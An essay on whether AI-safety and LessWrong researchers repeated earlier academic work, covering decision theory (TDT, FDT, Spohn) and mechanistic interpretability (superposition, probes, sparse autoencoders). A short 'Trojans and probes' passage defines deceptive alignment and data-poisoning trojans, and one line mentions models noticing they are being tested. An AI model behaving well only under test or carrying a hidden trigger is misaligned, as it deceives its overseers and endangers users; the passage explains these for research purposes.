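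Yudkowsky wrote about Newcomb's problem in 2008, with some scorn for people who lose and then complain that the game rewards irrationality. Muehlhauser points out in his list that philosophers had been having the same argument for decades. David Lewis, who defended taking both boxes, discussed the taunt "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" in 1981.

### Timeless decision theory and Spohn

Yudkowsky did not want to be an evidential decision theorist either, because an evidential theorist will avoid a harmless act if it is evidence of something bad. In the standard example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no damage. Someone who refuses to smoke because of the lesion gives up a pleasure without changing whether they have it. In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation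 it runs. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled that computation, so the prediction depends on its output, but whether the agent has the lesion does not.

According to Muehlhauser, Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, and in later papers, had already discovered this theory as a variant of causal decision theory. He named three features that they share:

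1. Both men draw the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and add a node for the process that produces the decision. Spohn's is an "intention node" and Yudkowsky's a "logical node".
2. Both work out what would follow from a decision by setting the value of that node and cutting it off from whatever lies upstream. (Muehlhauser later added "or screening off" to his description of this step.)
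3. Both calculate expected utility for each value the node could take, and choose the best.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the added node to both the player's action and the prediction. If the node's value is "take B alone", the player takes B and the predictor has probably filled it. If the value is "take both", the player takes both and B is probably empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking B alone and $11,000 for taking both, but this time the player gets them by asking what depends on the decision.

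Spohn recalls in *Dependency Equilibria* that he had fervently defended taking both boxes since 1978. He reversed his position in a 2012 paper, *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, which argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

The commenter who corrected Muehlhauser's list agreed that the two theories look very similar, but thought that Spohn lacked a crucial idea. That idea matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The two sit in separate rooms and can't affect each other, so a causal decision theorist defects.

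Spohn wanted to show that cooperating could be fully rational here even if the game is played only once. But an intention is in one player's head, and it isn't obvious why it should determine what the other player does. The commenter argued that Spohn had no good answer because he didn't think of a decision as the output of an algorithm that both players run. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither causes the other's result. LessWrong's contributors call this *logical correlation*.

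Yudkowsky probably rediscovered much of Spohn's machinery six years later, and he added an idea that extends it to separate agents. Muehlhauser's statement that Spohn had "previously discovered" TDT is too strong, though Muehlhauser acknowledged major differences in how the two men motivated and developed their theories.

Many LessWrong readers were slow to hear of Spohn's work. When somebody posted *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* there in 2023, a commenter linked to Spohn's 2012 paper, which another reader called "extremely impressive". Byrnes's practice of letting readers supply the earlier work succeeded in this case.

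### Did they need the literature?

In 2011, commenters on *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship* argued about whether TDT's developers should have been reading philosophers at all. One reader, who thought about decision theory mostly for fun, said that philosophers had produced nothing better than the causal and evidential theories, both of which were wrong, so anyone who had improved on those two was already ahead of the literature. His critic replied that many philosophers had tried to repair the two theories, often with concepts that Yudkowsky also discussed, and that the arguments that defeated their attempts might also defeat TDT.

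The first reader looked at an encyclopedia article on causal decision theory and found no insights he thought were as good as LessWrong's. The critic answered that it was absurd to judge a field without reading any of its papers. The reader admitted that he hadn't read them because reading papers was less fun than thinking about problems, and because it was fun to believe that only a small community had the answers.

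The critic also named Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper had discussed in 1978, as a problem that TDT should be able to handle. In a later version, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow, having already predicted, without ever being wrong, where the man will be. The man values his life at $1,000 and can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If he expects to stay, he concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that he would do better to flee. Once he expects to flee, the same reasoning favors staying. On one causal theorist's account, his deliberation settles when he is 50.05% confident of staying. Both options then look equally good and he may take either, although he dies whichever he chooses and fleeing also costs him $1.

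The reader answered that someone using TDT would see that Death will be waiting in whichever city they choose, but that a source of randomness Death can't predict gives a 50% chance of survival. This was a good answer, and three years later the philosopher Arif Ahmed published an objection to causal decision theory that relies on the same device. Suppose that fleeing is now free, survival is worth $1,000, and the man can buy a truly random coin for $1. Buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and without it he will certainly die. But a causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed. At least one of the two cities then has at least a 50% chance of being safe, and going there seems to be worth at least $500, so he doesn't buy the coin and he dies.

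By the end of the quarrel the reader had conceded that the outside view favoured his critic. He suggested that TDT's developers publish so that philosophers could improve or refute the theory.

### What the philosophers made of it

Levinstein and Soares (2020) eventually took up the problem, along with Ahmed's coin, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Ben Levinstein is an academic decision theorist, and Soares was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They defend functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, in which Death's prediction depends on the same function as the man's choice. Under FDT, the man buys the coin because he can expect nothing without it.

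They also add their own case, in which the man can climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 because he gets to talk to the gods, and surviving is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, a causal decision theorist can do better by going to one of the cities, so he never climbs, and he dies with nothing. Someone who follows FDT climbs and gets the $500.

By this time the citations had improved. Levinstein and Soares credit Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier with earlier related ideas, and they mention Spohn's theory as the one possible exception to their claim about Olympus. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same three, as well as Drescher. It would therefore be mostly wrong to say that the 2017 and 2020 papers failed to cite earlier work.

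Yudkowsky and Soares still had trouble publishing their own paper. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and asked for major revisions, and the journal then rejected it. He explains his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thought their paper made a significant point but was unclear and poorly argued, and he complained that it left out close precedents in Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares put online does cite Gauthier, but for a 1994 article.

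Schwarz's most serious technical objection is that an agent using FDT must suppose a mathematical falsehood when it imagines deciding differently. If FDT is a mathematical function that in fact recommends taking one box, then "FDT recommends taking both boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like 0 = 1. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so one could prove both that B would be empty if FDT recommended taking both boxes and that it would contain a million dollars. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions and that FDT needs one to succeed.

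Schwarz also thinks that some of FDT's advice is "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in this position again. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

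The dispute affects how we should read the claim in MIRI's *New paper* (2017) that FDT beats all earlier theories in every case Levinstein and Soares consider. People who refuse to pay may well do better over a lifetime, since they get fewer threats, but someone who has already received the threat does much worse by refusing. The two sides disagree about which of these comparisons matters. Schwarz doesn't accept Ahmed's coin as a refutation either. In *Dicing with death* he suggests that a causal theorist can rank choices even when none is stable, and that deciding to randomise may rank highest.

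Academic philosophers have not adopted FDT, but some discuss it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) mentions it as one of several theories that favour taking one box. Levinstein helped to develop FDT, so this isn't independent support. The critic of 2011 was largely right. The problem he named became central to the successor theory's main academic paper, and the referee's complaints were partly about overlooked earlier work.

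### Cooperating programs and unbeatable markets

LessWrong's contributors also asked how two computer programs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each could read the other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had published one solution in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program. However, even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation.

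A LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, rediscovered essentially the same solution, and by July 2012 a post on the forum was titled "AI cooperation is already studied in academia as 'program equilibrium'". By then cousin_it had moved on to an improved version, in which each program cooperates if it can *prove* that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, ensures that two such programs can find the proofs they need even if their code differs. The commenter who defended TDT against the comparison with Spohn knew of no academic precedent for this. When LessWrong contributors wrote it up in 2014, they used the established name, putting "Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic" in the subtitle.

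It is less clear whether *logical induction* was a rediscovery. MIRI researchers introduced it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They treat the probabilities as market prices and require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had already rebuilt much of probability theory in 2001 on a similar rule, that a gambler who never risks bankruptcy should not be able to become infinitely rich.

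Byrnes mentioned in 2023 that he had heard Shafer and Vovk's work contains many ideas that LessWrong readers credit to logical induction. He hadn't read it and wasn't sure who had told him, so this is weak evidence of rediscovery. The betting test is certainly older than logical induction. But Shafer and Vovk mostly apply it to forecasts of events, while the MIRI researchers were trying to describe sensible beliefs about mathematical statements before they are proved.

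## Has AI-safety research repeated existing machine-learning work?

Critics have made the same charge against AI-safety researchers, and have documented it best in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, or neurons, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody writes the resulting program, so nobody knows in advance how it works. Researchers compare their job to recovering readable source code from compiled software.

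One of their successes was finding the *induction head*. Given the text "ABABA", a language model will predict "B". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced this to components that together find an earlier "A" and use what came after it.

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student working on interpretability, wrote that the AI-safety interpretability community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. His post was the fifth in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. That May, he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that he values interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix faults in models.

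Casper had often heard people in the AI-safety community tell newcomers to read little and dive into projects, the opposite of Muehlhauser's advice. He had also co-written a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about the "circuits" approach that the safety community favoured, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work covered in only four.

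### Explaining a network by writing a program

Casper divided mechanistic interpretability into guessing what algorithm a network uses and testing the guess. He thought guessing was much harder and closely resembled *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs that meet a given specification. If researchers work from the network's structure instead of its inputs and outputs, the task is more like translating between programming languages. Both are old problems with their own textbooks, but neither has a solution that scales well. He concluded that mechanistic interpretability would not get past small examples unless researchers automated the guessing, and he listed existing methods for turning networks into decision trees or short programs.

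This is a useful comparison but weak evidence of reinvention. In program synthesis, any program that meets the specification will do, but a mechanistic explanation must also match how the particular network does the task. One commenter thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another reader pointed to earlier posts that had made a similar connection, and Casper replied that they drew analogies without providing methods. He also admitted that the existing methods had not scaled or been very useful for many practical problems, so safety researchers probably lost little by ignoring them.

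### Superposition and disentanglement

Casper's strongest example concerns *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described these neurons in 2020 and suggested that they were caused by *superposition*. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has neurons because each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and the directions overlap.

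Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, with these directions:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Later layers can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, so a rule that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features occur at once. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

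Casper pointed out that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had studied the "entanglement" of representations in 2012, and that a survey had since covered other researchers' work on disentangling them. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had even used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016, when writing about word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. They found that the vector for a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of vectors, one for each sense.

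Superposition is mostly a new name for entanglement, with an added hypothesis that also had a precedent. Entanglement is the general problem of several factors being mixed across the same units, and researchers who work on it often want a handful of factors, such as an object's shape and colour, to have a unit each. Superposition is a more specific explanation, that the network has more features than units. Arora's group had that idea for words, and Olah's group applied it to neurons.

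Casper thought Olah's group knew the entanglement literature, so this probably wasn't independent rediscovery. Their 2020 article mentioned it without a citation, and a 2022 follow-up from Anthropic discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. Casper complained that two groups were by then working on the same problem under different names. He made a similar complaint about another 2022 Anthropic paper, on making neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete. AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, already used a form of this competition.

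### Trojans and probes

The next pair is *deceptive alignment* and *trojans*. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing but has other aims, which it acts on later. A trojan is a hidden weakness, set off by a trigger, that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. Casper told Filan that in both cases it is hard to work out what a model will do on unusual inputs that normal tests don't contain.

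A commenter objected that deception is a fuzzier category than trojans, because whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and a deceptive model need not suddenly behave very differently when a trigger appears. Casper didn't consider the link between the two a major blind spot anyway, since many safety researchers understood it and were doing excellent work on trojans. They had recognized a related problem and made use of it, as Muehlhauser wanted people to do.

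Casper's last pair is a clearer case of renaming. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a way to tell from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. They trained a classifier on pairs of opposite statements, without labels showing which one was true. Training pushes the probabilities the classifier gives the two statements, $p^+$ and $p^-$, to add up to 1 and discourages it from giving both a probability of one half.

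Language researchers had been training classifiers on activations since about 2016 and called them *probes*. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name. He also complained that the paper didn't engage with the probing literature, although others had already trained probes without labels. He called this a nitpick, but the new name makes the paper harder to find.

### Swapping activations

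In December 2022, the AI-safety nonprofit Redwood Research published *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network. If an explanation implies that an activation doesn't matter for a task, researchers replace it with the activation from a different input and check whether the network still does the task as well. Casper liked the method as a test, but was more doubtful about using similar tools to *find* explanations by removing every part of the network that seems unnecessary for the task. He described this as ordinary network compression. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that deleting weights from a random, untrained network can be enough to make it perform a task. A part that does a task by itself may therefore do something else, or nothing, in the full network.

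A commenter suggested a closer precedent in the work of Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on *causal abstraction*. Since 2020 they had been testing whether a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a network, by checking whether each step of the algorithm has the same effects as the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two. Given 1, 2, 3, it outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on 4, 5, 6 and copies the activations thought to hold 4 + 5 = 9 into the first run, replacing those thought to hold 1 + 2. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and his co-authors call this swap an *interchange intervention*.

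Both methods test an explanation by moving activations between runs. Geiger's group mostly checked whether the answer changed as predicted, whereas Redwood checked whether performance survived when everything supposedly irrelevant had changed. The commenter hadn't looked into it closely and only suggested that this might be duplicated effort, but later work supports the suggestion. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and his co-authors argue that their theory can serve as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and restate causal scrubbing in its terms. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, credits Geiger and colleagues with first using causal abstraction to interpret AI models. The overlap doesn't show whether Redwood's researchers had read the earlier papers.

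Scott Garrabrant developed *finite factored sets*, a framework for reasoning about causes, at MIRI. Another commenter complained that posts about it never mentioned the many academics who also study causality without choosing the variables in advance. When a reader doubted that the academic work was doing the same thing, the commenter agreed that the two approaches were distinct and made the weaker claim that someone who doesn't know what hundreds of others have tried on a question is unlikely to add anything new.

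### Is a new name any use?

One reader strongly downvoted Casper's post for treating reinvention as a waste. The reader argued that describing a known idea in a new way can help people notice consequences they had missed. When Casper asked for the best case for reinventing things, the reader linked to a LessWrong essay on productive reframing.

The essay's main example is classical mechanics. Lagrange and Hamilton rewrote Newton's theory without changing its predictions, and physicists later built quantum mechanics on their versions. A physicist commented that his paper had about 200 citations even though almost everything in it was known in 1900.

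Casper replied that he had "no arguments with the existence of productive reframing", but that the essay gave him no reason to be glad of the redundant work he had described. He thought the separate vocabulary for superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity", and said it had confused him personally. He also thought that disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods for making networks easier to interpret from the start, and that the safety community hadn't.

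Casper made the stronger argument. Lagrange knew Newton's mechanics and could show how his own version followed from it, so readers gained a second way to think about mechanics without losing the first. That is a good argument for restating old ideas, but not for doing so without telling readers where they came from.

### Two communities with one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain how this separation came about. They also show that "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings:

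1. research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output;
2. any research on a network's internals;
3. any work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, which has close ties to AI safety;
4. all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

In the third meaning, the label depends on who wrote a paper, regardless of its methods. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, said the label seemed to be mainly about the authors' social network.

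Language researchers had been publishing analyses of neural networks since at least 2016. Their BlackboxNLP workshop started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which added a main track for interpretability in 2020. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" that year, but he was working on image classifiers. Most interpretability researchers in computer vision used *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affected a decision, and he wanted a name that set his approach apart. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, his approach was new in computer vision. It became less distinctive when his group switched to language models in 2021, because language researchers already studied individual neurons, attention and probes.

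Newcomers to the mechanistic community often came from outside machine learning, and many were worried about the risk of human extinction. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case it helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. Many academics therefore didn't know the community existed, and its members could easily mistake the academics' silence for lack of interest. Byrnes's plan of letting readers supply the earlier work is weak because the academics who know that work may not be among the readers.

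Once mechanistic interpretability papers reached academic conferences, some researchers complained that they overlooked or repeated earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for failing to engage with about five years of relevant work. Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe also found misplaced credit for *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model to another. Neel Nanda, who later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, traced the method to a 2022 paper in a popular guide he wrote that year, but two groups, one of them Geiger's, had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

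Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, so they had a stake in this history, but they are fairly generous to the newcomers. They say the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of attention heads interact, and they credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular.

### Did the older methods work better?

The best evidence on whether this neglect did any harm comes from *sparse autoencoders*, which became very popular after Anthropic reported promising results with them in 2023. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and then reconstructs the original from it:

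$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each non-zero entry in $z$. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable concept, and they usually have a language model label the entries.

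The basic method was not new. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) attributes it to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, and Arora's group had used a related technique, sparse coding, to separate the senses of a word.

A *linear probe* is simpler. The researcher collects examples with and without a concept and fits a single direction that tells them apart. A *difference in means* is even simpler. It is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

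*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. In the detection test, each method was used to detect whether a text contained a concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. In the steering test, each method was used to make the model include the concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

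| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

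With its usual labels, the sparse autoencoder was far worse at detecting concepts than a method that counts words without looking inside the model. But it nearly caught up when Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to choose the entry. The autoencoder had apparently found many of the concepts, and much of the gap came from the labels, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledged. Choosing entries this way didn't improve steering. The older methods weren't better at everything, though, since the linear probe steered even worse than the autoencoder.

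Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders in conditions where they ought to help. They trained probes on few examples, on very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, or on wrong labels, or tested them on data unlike the training data. Probes built on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat the baselines in any of these conditions. The team wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had been fooled by promising results several times, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

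At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. By December its leader was describing a wider change of direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argued for testing methods on concrete tasks related to safety instead of trying to understand a model completely. One of its examples was work at Anthropic on models that notice they are being tested, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

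A 2026 result partly reverses these findings. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the entries of Gemma's sparse autoencoders with tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched each tag to an entry that was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the 11 forums they used, these entries steered the model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

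Jørgensen and Hansen's test was easier, however. They picked the concepts that the autoencoder represented best, while Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the concepts were probably simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for every concept, so a shared strength can't explain the improvement. The result still strengthens the case that bad labels were a large part of the problem. It also came from treating the autoencoder as a set of linear probes with unknown labels, which is an idea from the older literature.

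The inventors of a new method that loses to an old baseline may have known the baseline well and expected to beat it, so the loss doesn't show that they hadn't read the literature. Sparse autoencoders were also meant to find concepts nobody has thought to look for, which ordinary probes can't do. Casper wrote in *EIS XIII* in May 2024 that Anthropic had yet to show that its sparse autoencoders were more useful than baselines in practice, and that members of its team knew of this criticism. He didn't think the research was misguided.

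The case is stronger that the newcomers repeated an old mistake. Around 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and concluded that probing results mean little without proper controls. Kantamneni and colleagues learned much the same lesson about baselines from their own experiments in 2025. If the people building sparse autoencoders in 2023 had taken the earlier findings seriously, they might have run baseline comparisons a year or two sooner. That is a guess, but such a delay is a more plausible harm than the loss of any particular method.

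### Signs of convergence

The two communities have moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, alongside academics such as Geiger and David Bau. Casper is also an author. Co-authorship doesn't prove that the two communities use each other's work, so *AxBench* is better evidence. Geiger, Potts and their co-authors tested autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released, and thanked Nanda for advice on choosing features. A grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI-safety research, partly funded the work. Potts also wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company.

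The convergence has been uneven. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers were submitting more papers to general machine-learning conferences, but still not to the specialised language-processing venues where people had worked on the same problems for years. After sparse autoencoders had produced disappointing results, a LessWrong commenter still asked why the community ignored most outside interpretability research, and recommended reading "a little more widely".
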